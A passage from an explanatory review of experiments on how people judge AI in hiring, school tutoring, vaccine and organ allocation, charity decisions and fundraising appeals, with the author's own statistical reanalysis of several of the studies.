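Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, so a human decision-maker mattered about as much to applicants as removing two-thirds of the errors. The audit mattered least, presumably because it gives an individual applicant nothing to use. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an audit and a notice about how to ask for an alternative process, but employers do not have to offer that process.

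None of the procedural features became more valuable as errors rose. A non-significant result could reflect too little data, so the researchers decided before seeing the results to treat changes of up to 5 points as negligible. The whole interval for the change in value lies within that limit for the appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit. The interval for human decision-makers is not entirely within it, but their value if anything fell, and the fall was not significant under a different statistical model.

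The appeal is the most telling case. Each percentage point of error was worth about 28.5 / 20 = 1.43 points of choice. Suppose applicants value an appeal only because it reverses a fixed share s of wrongful rejections. If the system wrongly rejects e per cent, then

value of the appeal = 1.43 × s × e

If an appeal reversed a share s of wrongful rejections, the value of those reversals would grow by 28.5 × s points as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The interval allows growth of at most 2.2 points, so s can be at most about 0.08. In a system with a 20% error rate, reversing 8% of wrongful rejections would be worth about 2 points, but applicants valued the appeal at over 15.

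Wang and colleagues point out that applicants might expect appeals to work less well in an error-prone system. This is unlikely to explain the figures entirely, because applicants would have to believe that reviewers catch every mistake when the system wrongly rejects 10% but only about a third of them when it wrongly rejects 30%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. That caution seems right, because the results do not quite establish that people do. An appeal gives every rejected applicant a second chance, including those the system was right to reject, so they benefit however accurate the system is. Self-interest would therefore produce the same flat pattern. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the employer's system is better than its stated error rate.

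The choices were hypothetical and the features were free, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Real applicants also put up with procedures they dislike. On five-point scales, participants rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 and the legitimacy of such hiring at 2.85. An employer that receives many applications therefore cannot infer that applicants accept its system.

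### A reviewer in name only

The job seekers' choices suggest that an organisation could gain acceptance by adding a human decision-maker for show. They liked a human who chooses only among applicants the AI has let through (+25.7 points) almost as much as one who considers every applicant with the AI's advice (+28.7), even though the first never reads the application of someone the AI has wrongly rejected. The 3-point difference did not grow even when wrongful rejections tripled.

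Reviewers who look at every case often fail to improve the decisions. Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity because people anchored on the score. In two simulated-court experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), wrong advice from an AI distorted people's verdicts, especially when they saw it before making up their own minds.

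Professionals can also make the opposite mistake of overriding an algorithm too often. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites a study of real judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The paper suggests that one motive for overriding is that someone who never does so will struggle to justify having a job.

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone has to answer for the decision, and the job seekers evidently wanted more from a human than fewer mistakes. This argument is good only if the reviewer actually considers the case. If people value a human reviewer because being heard shows respect, an official who signs without reading the file doesn't show them that respect, and their acceptance rests on a misunderstanding.

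Organisations can make human review more than a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions: the system must respond to the human's reasons, and someone must be able to trace its behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. Review by someone who has to clear hundreds of files a day is unlikely to meet either. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should record their own view before seeing the AI's output. Appeals have an advantage over routine checking because rejected people choose which cases a human examines and can supply facts the AI never had. None of these experiments measured how often appeals correct a decision.

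Under the Court of Justice's ruling on OQ's loan, a lender cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee confirm the result, because the court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score.

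## AI compared with experts, waiting lists and lotteries

An organisation allocating something scarce can use an AI or a human reviewer, but it can also form a queue, draw lots, apply a fixed rule or help whoever asks. Esch and colleagues asked people to judge an AI that allocated kindergarten places, but gave them no alternative to compare it with. Most other experiments have compared AI only with a human. Two studies compared algorithms with a wider range of methods, and they reached opposite results.

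### Tutors for struggling students

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed a probability sample of 4,378 American parents in November 2021. Such samples are rare in this field. The parents read about a school district that could afford private tutors for only 15% of the many ninth-graders who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district was considering using an algorithm to choose the students instead of its current method.

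The algorithm would analyse ten years of student records, including test scores, grades, attendance and family finances, to find what predicts failing ninth grade. It would identify the students most likely to fail, and school counsellors would give them tutors. Johnson and Zhang randomly assigned each parent one of four current methods and asked whether that method or the algorithm was fairer. All the methods took account of schoolwork and family finances.

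| Current method | How it worked | Thought the algorithm fairer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | Every student could win, but those in need had better odds | 81% |
| Simple rule | A cut-off for test scores and family income | 61% |
| Counsellors | Their own judgement and knowledge of the students | 54–56% |
| Parent requests | Parents applied if their child needed help they couldn't pay for | 54–56% |

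Averaged across the four comparisons, 63% of parents thought the algorithm fairer. Without the lottery, the average would have been 57%. About 1,100 parents judged each pairing, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points before weighting, so the algorithm's lead over counsellors and parent requests was narrow. Parents also rated how sure they were on a scale from 1 (the current method is definitely fairer) to 5 (the algorithm definitely is), with 3 meaning "not sure". The average was 3.57 against the lottery and about 3.1 against counsellors and parent requests.

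The average was close to 3, but parents probably held strong opinions on both sides. Of parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than parent requests, compared with 40% of those with a high school education or less. Johnson and Zhang had expected less educated parents to dislike a system based on requests, because earlier research found that schools respond more readily to well-off parents who push. Among liberals, 62% thought the algorithm fairer, compared with 32% of conservatives, and race made little consistent difference.

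The parents also explained their choices in writing. Johnson and Zhang sorted 422 of the answers by hand and had an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sort the rest. On answers held back for checking, the model agreed with the researchers 86% to 91% of the time. Nearly all parents wanted the tutors to go to the students who needed them most, but they disagreed about how to recognise need. Those who chose the algorithm liked that it was impersonal, and one wrote that it "doesn't care who the student is". Those who preferred counsellors or parents disliked it for the same reason, and one wrote, "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on."

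### A study that found the opposite

*Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative* (2026), published in *AI and Society*, reports how more than 1,400 people judged five ways of sharing out five kinds of goods. Algorithms ranked near the bottom for moral desirability, largely because people found them hard to understand.

Johnson and Zhang also compared five methods, including the algorithm, and the algorithm beat each of the others. A small difference in study design would not normally move something from the top of a ranking to near the bottom. To explain the gap, it helps to look first at how people judge the alternatives when no AI is involved, and at whether "fairer" and "better" mean the same thing to them.

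### Lotteries and queues

*Lottery or Triage*, a study of public preferences on scarce medical care, reports that early in the pandemic, experts writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended random allocation for patients with similar chances of recovery and advised against first come, first served.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for lotteries in automated decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that people can have a claim to a good, meaning that others owe it to them as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and their claims have strengths of 51 and 49. An algorithm that ranks them gives the kidney to the first patient every time. Broome thought this unfair, because someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. A lottery weighted by the strength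 of the claims gives the patients chances of 51% and 49%. The argument seems even stronger when a model predicts the strengths, since its predictions can easily be wrong by more than two points.

Large majorities of every group of parents thought the algorithm fairer than the lottery Johnson and Zhang described, even though that lottery was weighted by need, much as Broome proposed. One parent objected that a lottery "may miss a student that really needs it". In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, people rated the fairness of eight ways of allocating ventilators. Giving them to the patients with the best chance of survival rated highest, averaging 5.0. First come, first served averaged 3.3, and random selection came last at 2.4.

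Research on ordinary goods suggests why. Franklin Shaddy and Anuj Shah ran six studies in which buyers used money, time, effort or connections to get something scarce. People judged each scheme by whether the goods would reach those who wanted or needed them most, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Random selection ignores both want and need. The American Marketing Association's *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services* (2021) adds that which method seems fairest depends on how similar people's preferences are. If everyone wants something equally, there is no benefit in sorting people by preference, and a lottery seems less unfair.

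An algorithm that predicts need or benefit does what people seem to want from an allocation, so they would probably prefer it to a lottery in almost any setting. It is harder to judge whether they would prefer it to a waiting list, because the two can be the same thing. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney on what people call a waiting list. Data & Society, a research institute, explains that this system is a matching process that weighs medical, ethical and logistical factors. According to Marketplace, an algorithm has chosen the recipients since 1987. When people tell researchers that kidneys should be allocated by the waiting list and not by an algorithm, both options may therefore refer to the same system.

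### More impartial, but not preferred

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) found that people can think an AI is more impartial than a human and still want the human to decide. They asked 118 online participants to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would decide by personal judgement, and at the other, an AI would decide from large amounts of data. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18, yet 76.7% wanted the human to decide.

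Claudy and colleagues call this paradoxical, but their own data suggest that applicants care little about impartiality when they expect to charm the interviewer. One participant wrote that "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." On a similar scale, participants rated their chance of getting the job 2.68 points higher with the human.

The next experiment varied the human's bias. In it, 369 people chose between an AI that ignored characteristics such as race, age and class, and a human who had preferences about them. The decisions were about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the human's bias would help the participant, 63% chose the human. When it would hurt them, 19% did. When they didn't know whether it would help or hurt them, 37% did.

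So the preference for humans reversed once people knew that the human was biased, but the pattern is also roughly what self-interest predicts. If participants cared only about their own chances, and thought that an unknown bias was as likely to help as to hurt, the share choosing the human should fall about midway between the other two:

(63 + 19) / 2 = 41%

The actual 37% is within sampling error of that. Better evidence that some people value impartiality for itself comes from the 37% who turned down a human biased in their favour, although the job was imaginary, so they lost nothing by refusing. The descriptions also explain much of the result, since they guaranteed that the AI was impartial and stated the human's prejudice as a fact.

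Bigman and colleagues (2021) also reported that the threat of racial and economic inequality increases people's preference for algorithms. But people do not always assume that a machine is less biased. In the RAND experiment, participants gave AI and human staff similar ratings for bias.

### Why the two studies disagree

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, June 2026) reviewed economic experiments published since 2020 and concluded that simple accounts of algorithm aversion or appreciation do not fit the evidence. The two allocation studies are a good example, and they differ in at least five ways that could matter.

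The wording of the questions may well explain the difference. Johnson and Zhang asked which method was *fairer*, while the 2026 study measured moral desirability. A parent can think an algorithm is the most even-handed way to pick students and still think it a poor way for a school to treat children. Claudy and colleagues found a similar split among applicants, who rated the AI more impartial but chose the human. The parallel isn't exact, because the second question put to them was about their own prospects, not morality. But the result does show that people can rate AI highly for even-handedness and still reject it.

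How the researchers described the algorithm probably matters about as much. The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study learned what data the algorithm would use and what it would predict, then had to explain this in their own words before judging it. People who have just done that are unlikely to object that an algorithm is incomprehensible, which was the main complaint in the 2026 study. The Living Library's *Do People Like Algorithms* summarises surveys in which a brief description of an algorithm's data changed the preferences of a large share of people, though at least a third had a clear preference that brief information did not change. Explanations made no difference in Esch and colleagues' vignettes, but those participants already knew whether they had got what they wanted, which may have outweighed everything else.

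The American parents also read that school counsellors would use the algorithm and assign the tutors. They may have pictured a familiar person with a new tool, while someone asked about "algorithms" in general pictures no person. Job seekers valued a human decision-maker about as much as a two-thirds cut in errors, so mentioning even a small human role could have raised parents' support for the algorithm considerably.

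Among parents, changing the alternative moved the algorithm's share of the votes by up to 27 points, more than changing any other feature that Johnson and Zhang varied, but the algorithm still won all four comparisons. It would rank near the bottom only against more attractive alternatives. A surgeon choosing among patients might be one, since people prefer human experts to AI but are indifferent between AI and non-experts in the pooled data.

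The type of decision seems to matter less, although the evidence is thin. In Claudy and colleagues' second experiment, changing the human's bias accounted for 22% of the variation in people's choices, after setting other sources aside, while changing the decision, for example from a loan to a layoff, accounted for 3%. High stakes don't always lead people to reject AI either. Participants in a British study, *Should AI allocate livers for transplant*, appeared to support using it for that purpose. Still, tutoring is an easy case in one respect, because it helps children who are behind to catch up. Johnson and Zhang wonder whether the liberal, educated parents who liked the algorithm would still like it if it chose students for a selective school on merit.

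Differences between the samples probably cannot explain the result. Most studies recruit volunteers online, who tend to be more liberal than the public. Among the parents, liberals were the most inclined to favour an algorithm, so an opt-in sample would, if anything, overstate support for it. Opinion has also become less favourable since 2021, but a shift as large as Switzerland's 7.5 points could have erased only the algorithm's narrow lead over counsellors and parent requests, not its 62-point lead over the lottery.

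The most likely explanation is therefore that people were judging different things. Many find the idea of an algorithm allocating a scarce good morally unappealing, but many of the same people would call a particular algorithm fairer than their school's current method once it had been explained to them. Nobody has tested this directly by giving both questions, and both kinds of description, to randomly chosen groups from one sample.

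### When parents learned of a bias

After the parents had judged which method was fairer, Johnson and Zhang told them that the district had adopted the algorithm. They said that a year later, the district found that the algorithm wrongly rated students who moved often as low need, because it lacked their records from other districts. These students often came from poorer families, and the algorithm never recommended them for a tutor. Johnson and Zhang then asked which method the district should use.

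At first, 63% thought the algorithm was fairer, but afterwards only 43% wanted the district to use it. Of those who had originally chosen the algorithm, 37% later recommended against it.

These figures imply that a few parents moved the other way. Those who stuck with the algorithm made up 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%, of the whole sample. The remaining 3 points must have come from the 37% who first chose another method, so about one in eleven of them switched to the algorithm after reading that it was biased. Perhaps they expected the district to fix the records, or thought a less fair method could still be worth using. Some may have clicked carelessly. If the algorithm's original supporters switched away for similar reasons at the same rate, the news itself changed the minds of roughly 28% of them, not 37%.

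After the update, opposition was strongest among parents whose circumstances were closest to those of the students harmed. Among parents who had first chosen the algorithm, about 44% of those with incomes under $30,000 turned against it, compared with 36% of those earning over $100,000. The gap by education was similar, with about 44% of parents with a high school education or less turning against it, compared with 34% of college graduates. Black and Hispanic parents did not differ significantly from White parents, while Asian parents were about 9 points less likely than White parents to object. Liberals were not significantly more likely to object than conservatives, although Johnson and Zhang had expected them to be.

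Johnson and Zhang interpret the income and education gaps as a sign that people object more when a bias could hurt people like them. That is plausible, but less educated parents were less keen on the algorithm from the start, so those who chose it may have been less sure of their choice and easier to put off, whatever the news was about.

Sociologists have warned that algorithms can make inequality look legitimate because people think of them as objective. The results partly support this, since most of the algorithm's supporters kept supporting it even after learning that it never helped a whole group of poor children. But Johnson and Zhang told people nothing bad about the other methods. A parent who learned that counsellors had overlooked the same children might have supported the counsellors just as firmly. Claudy and colleagues' participants, who heard about human prejudice instead, became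 more favourable to the AI, so it seems likely that people move away from whichever decision-maker they have just learned is biased.

### Vaccines for teachers or prisoners

*Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022) describes two public failures of automated allocation from the first months of Covid-19 vaccination. One was at Stanford's medical centre in December 2020, where an algorithm gave priority to older staff and ignored exposure to infected patients. It put administrators and doctors working from home ahead of most front-line doctors, and the hospital's resident doctors protested.

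In Bavaria, the algorithm had to rank a risk group made up of people aged 80 or over and younger people such as medical staff. It scored the over-80s by their true age and gave each younger person a random score between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old scored 80. If every whole number from 80 to 100 was equally likely, a younger person outranked them with a probability of

20 / 21 ≈ 95%

Against a 90-year-old the probability was 10/21, or about 48%. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and officials had to contact them by hand.

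Lünich and Kieslich tested how people judge an allocation that is unpopular but not botched. They surveyed 1,602 Germans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that either an algorithm or human decision-makers had given vaccine priority to either teachers or prisoners. Participants then judged the legitimacy of the decision, which Lünich and Kieslich understand as people's willing compliance with it, a concept close to acceptance.

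People found the decision less legitimate when it favoured a group they did not want to favour, and this penalty did not detectably depend on whether a human or an algorithm had decided. The comparison is a difference between two differences, which is harder to estimate than a single one. With 1,602 people in four groups, its standard error is about

4 / √1,602 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations

so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of less than about 0.2. It does make a large gap unlikely. Judgements about who deserves a vaccine are also not purely judgements of fairness, because a person who dislikes prisoners may call any decision that helps them illegitimate.

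The German public as a whole was ambivalent about whether automated systems were a workable way to distribute vaccines, but people who trusted such systems in general were more likely to think they were. However, trusting the decision-maker, whether human or machine, did not make people more forgiving when it put the wrong group first.

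## How AI affects willingness to give

Donors who dislike how a charity or hospital uses AI can stop giving, whereas people who object to automated lending may have nowhere else to borrow. AI can affect donors by choosing who receives the gift, by writing or delivering the request, or by being part of the surroundings when somebody asks, as in a shop without staff. Researchers have run far more experiments on requests than on the choice of recipients, where the fairness of the outcome matters most.

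### Donating organs that an AI allocates

Transplant services depend on donors or their families agreeing to give organs. If enough people thought an AI allocated organs unfairly, donations could fall and patients could die as a result, however accurate the AI was.

The most direct evidence is a small pilot survey from 2023, *Should AI allocate livers for transplant*. Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues recruited 200 British adults through Prolific and excluded 28 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 172, 69.2% found it acceptable to allocate livers with AI, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally. Asked whether they agreed that "I would be less likely to donate my organs" if AI were used to allocate livers, 72.7% disagreed, 16.8% were neutral and 10.5% agreed.

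That 10.5% is only 18 people, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 15%, even if Prolific's volunteers were typical of the British public.

Most people who are uneasy about AI allocation do not seem to expect it to make them less likely to donate. In the pilot, 30.8% did not rate AI allocation acceptable. Even if all 18 people who would be less likely to donate came from that group, they would make up only a third of it.

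Participants could not say that AI would make them more likely to donate, because the statement mentioned only a fall. Some might have, since 82% thought AI would make less biased decisions than humans. Participants may also not have known how British hospitals already choose recipients. Since 2018 the health service has ranked most liver patients with an algorithm, the Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 21 facts about the recipient with 7 about the donor. Moving to a more complex AI would therefore be a smaller change than the question probably suggested.

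Two years later, the same team looked at the reasons a patient might lose priority. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary patients who are twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because of an unfavourable immune system and the other because they are likely to skip medication. The team surveyed 172 British adults, the same number as before and possibly the same people, and randomly split them into two groups. Moving the patient down the list was acceptable to 69.8% of those who considered a prediction about taking medication and 91.9% of those who considered a prediction unrelated to behaviour. With about 86 people in each group, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points.

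So people care why a patient loses out, even when the medical benefit is much the same. Few participants wanted to consider predicted crime (24.7%) or future contribution to society (21.2%). An AI could use such information without anyone intending it. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that the British score already counts hepatitis C, which partly reflects the chance that someone injects drugs. These answers are about what people find acceptable, though, and someone who disapproves of a rule may still stay on the donor register.

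### Charities that choose beneficiaries with AI

The British public seems less comfortable with charities using AI to decide whom to help. According to Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support*, the research group CharityTracker polled a representative sample of 3,000 UK adults in December 2025. It found that 33% considered this use acceptable and 38% considered it unacceptable. This was the least accepted use in the poll, behind detecting fraud (64%), office work such as scheduling (53%) and answering enquiries (41%).

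The gap between 69% for livers and 33% for charities is too large to be chance, but the two samples differ in more than the decision they were asked about. The liver participants were online volunteers who had just read an explanation of AI, and the 69% includes those who answered "slightly acceptable". People may also see ranking liver patients as a medical calculation and charity as an act of compassion that they want a person to perform.

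Opposition was higher among people who do not use AI themselves. They made up 32% of the sample, and 49% of them found it unacceptable for AI to help choose beneficiaries. The figure for everyone else must therefore be about

(38 − 0.32 × 49) / 0.68 ≈ 33%

The gap may come from unfamiliarity with AI or from a dislike that keeps people from using it, as with the American figures on trust and use.

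The headline is about lost trust, but respondents were asked about acceptability, not giving. Earlier research by the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), a British charity that connects donors with causes, didn't measure giving either. CAF's *What the public think of charities using AI*, published in early 2024, surveyed 6,102 people in ten countries. Overall, 37% focused on the opportunities and 22% on the risks, a net score of +15. Kenya scored +44, the United Kingdom +5 and Australia −4.

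CAF found that the net score rose from +5 among people who do not donate to +30 among the most generous donors, and concluded that charities can embrace AI without fear of alienating these donors. That conclusion goes too far, because generous donors also follow charities' use of AI more closely. If a charity they supported was using AI, 77% of them would pay a fair amount or a great deal of attention to what it said about this, compared with 44% of non-donors. Donors who approve of AI in general but watch closely may be quicker than others to leave a charity that uses it badly. Focus group participants raised biased decisions as a serious risk.

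In *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo worked on an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, to allocate donations to non-profit organisations. They wanted it to be fair and motivating as well as efficient, which makes sense because the service would stop if its donors and volunteers lost interest.

### Telling donors that AI made the appeal

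Experiments on fundraising appeals are much closer to actual giving. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave participants fundraising letters written by AI or by people. Both kinds raised donations by similar amounts when participants didn't know who had written them. When the researchers disclosed AI's involvement, the gain disappeared, even if AI had only edited a human's letter. The disclosure, rather than the quality of the letters, must have put people off.

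Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026) found a similar loss on Facebook, according to a summary by Russell James, a professor of charitable planning, in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. They showed users the same charity appeal with the same image, but told some of them that the image was AI-generated. Clicks fell by about 25%. In their later experiments, intended donations also fell, whether the charity had used AI to write the appeal or only for routine tasks such as targeting donors.

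Xiang and Ye (2025), in *Impact of Introducing an AI Writing Assistant in Charitable Crowdfunding*, analysed records from a large crowdfunding platform and found that fundraising results got worse after the platform introduced an AI writing tool. The decline may have nothing to do with disclosure. Donors may have recognised the style, or fundraisers may have written weaker descriptions with the tool than they would have alone. AI text does not always raise less money, since Niu and colleagues' AI-written letters did as well as human ones.

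Surveys of donors have similar findings, but their questions are often leading. In *Wise Giving Wednesday*, Give.org, which evaluates American charities, reports that 55% of people would be discouraged from giving by an appeal with AI-generated images that no staff member had checked for accuracy. The share was 70% among those with household incomes of $200,000 or more. An unchecked appeal sounds careless with or without AI, so these figures probably overstate the objection to AI.

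### Why disclosure puts donors off

Researchers have proposed many explanations for the drop in donations. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) reports four studies from Jinan University in China, in which people who learned that AI had designed an appeal were more likely to suspect manipulation. Zhao and colleagues found that the charity seemed less authentic and more concerned with financial targets. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz (2025) found that perceived authenticity, manipulative intent and commitment to the cause all helped to explain why people gave less support to environmental appeals. Earlier experiments by Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, identified credibility as the explanation. They also cite a 2023 study by Arango, Singaraju and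 Niininen that attributed the drop to weaker empathy and less anticipated guilt.

These explanations overlap. A reader who suspects a charity of manipulation will probably also rate its appeal as insincere, hard to believe and less moving, so a team that measures any one of these is likely to find that it explains the drop in donations. Researchers also measured these ratings rather than varying them experimentally, so a general dislike of AI could lower both the ratings and the donations.

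Changing what donors believe about the charity's motives is a better test. When Zhao and colleagues added that the charity used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children", the loss disappeared. The Jinan studies also found that disclosure did less damage if the organisation explained that AI reduced its overheads, such as promotion and administration costs, though how well this worked depended on the organisation's size.

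Because the researchers added the explanation themselves, these results provide stronger evidence than the questionnaires do that suspicion about motives matters. But the explanation also tells donors that more of their money will reach the children, which might raise donations even to a charity that doesn't use AI. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to tell some donors that a charity saved money in another way, such as by having volunteers write the appeal.

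People seem to expect more of charities than of companies. In Zhao and colleagues' final experiment, participants could pay whatever they liked for a canvas bag. Some bought it from a company that passed the money to a children's charity, and others got it from the charity in return for a donation. Disclosing that AI was used in the campaign lowered payments to the charity but not to the company. James suggests that people treat a charity more like a friend, and are disappointed when a friend has a machine write to them. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

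Most of this research is about ordinary appeals, and AI can work in some of them. In an animal shelter campaign described in the University of Cincinnati's *How AI might help nonprofits* (2025), AI-made messages seemed less emotionally authentic than human ones, but a joke about saving a bird by adopting a cat appealed to people despite its AI images. Public reactions can be harsher when the pictures show human suffering. A University of East Anglia report, based on 171 AI-generated images and more than 400 public comments, warns that charities may damage their reputations, though the comments come from people who feel strongly enough to write them.

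### When the AI does the asking

An AI can also be the fundraiser. Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University of China ran three experiments for *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025). In the first, which Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes in detail, 345 people read an appeal for a seriously ill girl. The researchers randomly varied whether the appeal came from an AI or a human, and whether it was in the first person ("I lost my home") or the third ("She lost her home"). Each participant had 100 tokens, convertible into real money, and could keep them or give some away. The table shows the average gift.

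| Fundraiser | First person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 | 62.5 |

People gave the AI about 5 tokens less on average. The standard error of that gap is about

½ × √(2.8² + 2.6² + 2.2² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.5

so it is on the border of what chance could produce. The style of the story made a difference of about 25 tokens in either direction. If each fundraiser tells the story in the way that suits it, the human's lead is again about 5 tokens, with a standard error of 3.7. A charity that chose the wrong style would lose far more than one that chose an AI.

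Talhelm had expected first-person appeals to sound strange coming from a machine. In the second experiment, with 355 people and an appeal for a bereaved student in need, he and his colleagues measured sympathy and credibility, and only sympathy explained the pattern. In the third, with 663 people and a disaster appeal, the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named person. All participants knew when an AI was asking. AI messages written to pass as human did worse.

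Participants also thought the human fundraisers were more manipulative than the AI, which is the opposite of what the Jinan studies found about AI-designed appeals. The difference may be whose motives people considered. If a charity discloses that it used AI to design an advert, people wonder why the charity did so. They judge the AI itself when it is the one asking for a donation, and they suspect a person of wanting something more readily than they suspect a machine, as they did with Nyilasy and colleagues' compliance officers.

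Chatbots seem to be better at asking for donations when they talk about how a charity will spend the money. In four experiments in *When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025), people found a message about a charity's values and mission less credible when it came from a chatbot instead of a human. They also trusted the charity less and were less willing to donate. Messages about spending worked better for the chatbot, but the type of message made no significant difference for a human. Giving the chatbot a human-like appearance reduced the problem.

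People's general opinions of AI may matter little to how much they donate once they are talking to a chatbot. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that represented a fictional charity. How favourable they were towards AI in general accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their donations, and even that could be due to chance. How trustworthy and competent they found the chatbot accounted for 22%. A charity can therefore learn only a little from national polls about AI about how its own donors will react.

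### Shops without staff

AI may also lower giving even when it plays no part in the request. Marketing researchers ran nine experiments on whether people become less helpful after visiting places where machines have replaced staff. Their hypothesis is that small talk at a till reminds people that they belong to a community, and that people don't get this reminder in a shop without staff.

The first experiment is weaker than the researchers suggest. They asked 390 Americans to imagine an automated grocery shop or a staffed one, or to describe their last shopping trip. Participants could then write an encouraging letter to orphans, if they wished. Letters averaged 28.7 words after the automated shop, 32.5 after the staffed one and 33.5 after the ordinary trip. But lengths ranged from 0 to 333 words, and with about 130 people in each group the standard error of the difference between the two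 shops is about

√(35.1² / 130 + 44.9² / 130) ≈ 5.0 words

which is larger than the difference itself. The researchers got a highly significant result because they used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its average. Here the variance was more than 40 times the average, so the model was far too confident.

Other experiments in the series give stronger evidence. On a university campus in Singapore, assistants stood outside two neighbouring shops of the same chain, one automated and one with staff, and asked 131 customers to volunteer for a student buddy programme. Customers leaving the automated shop offered an average of 1.6 hours a month, compared with 2.8 for those leaving the staffed shop. The gap is too large to be chance, but customers had chosen their own shop, and someone in no mood to talk might both prefer the shop without staff and turn down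 a buddy programme.

In a hotel experiment, researchers randomly assigned 192 students to a presentation by a human or humanoid robot receptionist. The students then chose between a short survey and a longer one that would help the hotel more. Of those who had met the human, 61% chose the longer survey, compared with 45% of those who had met the robot. In another experiment, 246 Britons rated how likely they were to buy a £1 felt flower to support orphans. The average rating was 5.8 out of 9 after they imagined a staffed shop and 4.8 after they imagined an automated one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

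People who imagined the automated shop also felt much less connected to others, and statistically this accounted for most of the drop in willingness to buy a flower. The researchers then tried to manipulate connectedness itself by having 300 people unscramble sentences about relying either on others or on themselves, and then read about a restaurant with human or robot waiters. After the sentences about self-reliance, people who read about robots were less willing to volunteer for the Salvation Army than those who read about humans (2.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5). After the sentences about relying on others, the type of waiter made no detectable difference. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the difference between the two results was barely significant (p = 0.047).

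People may not notice such an effect in themselves. Of 79 consumers asked in advance, 76% said that shopping in an automated shop would not change their willingness to donate. If both results are right, polls that ask people how AI would affect their giving may miss part of the effect.

### Volunteers judged by an AI

People also give their time, and they may give less if a machine judges their work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026), Abel, Dawi and colleagues recruited 2,280 Americans, and 1,491 of them agreed to volunteer for a few minutes. The task was to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that an AI would evaluate the message and others that a group of people would, and offered some volunteers in each condition a bonus for good messages.

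Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those who expected an AI to judge them spent 36 to 40 seconds (12% to 14%) less on writing. The AI had no detectable effect on committed volunteers. The bonus made people work longer but did not remove the effect of the AI. Telling volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages did not remove it either, although they believed this.

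The lost effort probably did little harm to the charity. An extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a gain of only 0.08 standard deviations in quality, so losing 40 seconds would lower quality by about 0.02. Across all volunteers, AI evaluation lowered message quality only when there was no bonus, and that result was borderline. The larger risk is that volunteers with little commitment stop coming, which a ten-minute online study cannot measure.

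Volunteers rated the AI as less fair, less transparent and worse at recognising good messages. In a mediation analysis, Abel and colleagues found that doubts about the AI's ability explained much more of the drop in effort than fairness or transparency did. This comparison is only correlational, and the fairness rating was about how the AI would evaluate messages, not who would receive food.

### Does distributive justice change giving?

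Research that didn't involve AI suggests that donors care about distributive justice. Behavioral Scientist's *Spreading the Wealth* describes an experiment in which 294 people could donate up to $1 of their earnings to real people asking for help on a crowdfunding site. Just over half donated, and 62.7% of the donors divided their money among everyone who had asked. Participants also rated fairness, impact and efficiency, and their fairness ratings best predicted what they did. But they gave these ratings after deciding, so those who divided their money equally may have called that fair to justify their choice.

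In further experiments on the same habit, people found it fairer to concentrate help on one person if that person seemed needier than the rest. They also gave more in total when more people were asking, as long as they decided on each request separately. So ideas about fairness can affect how people divide their gifts, and possibly how much they give.

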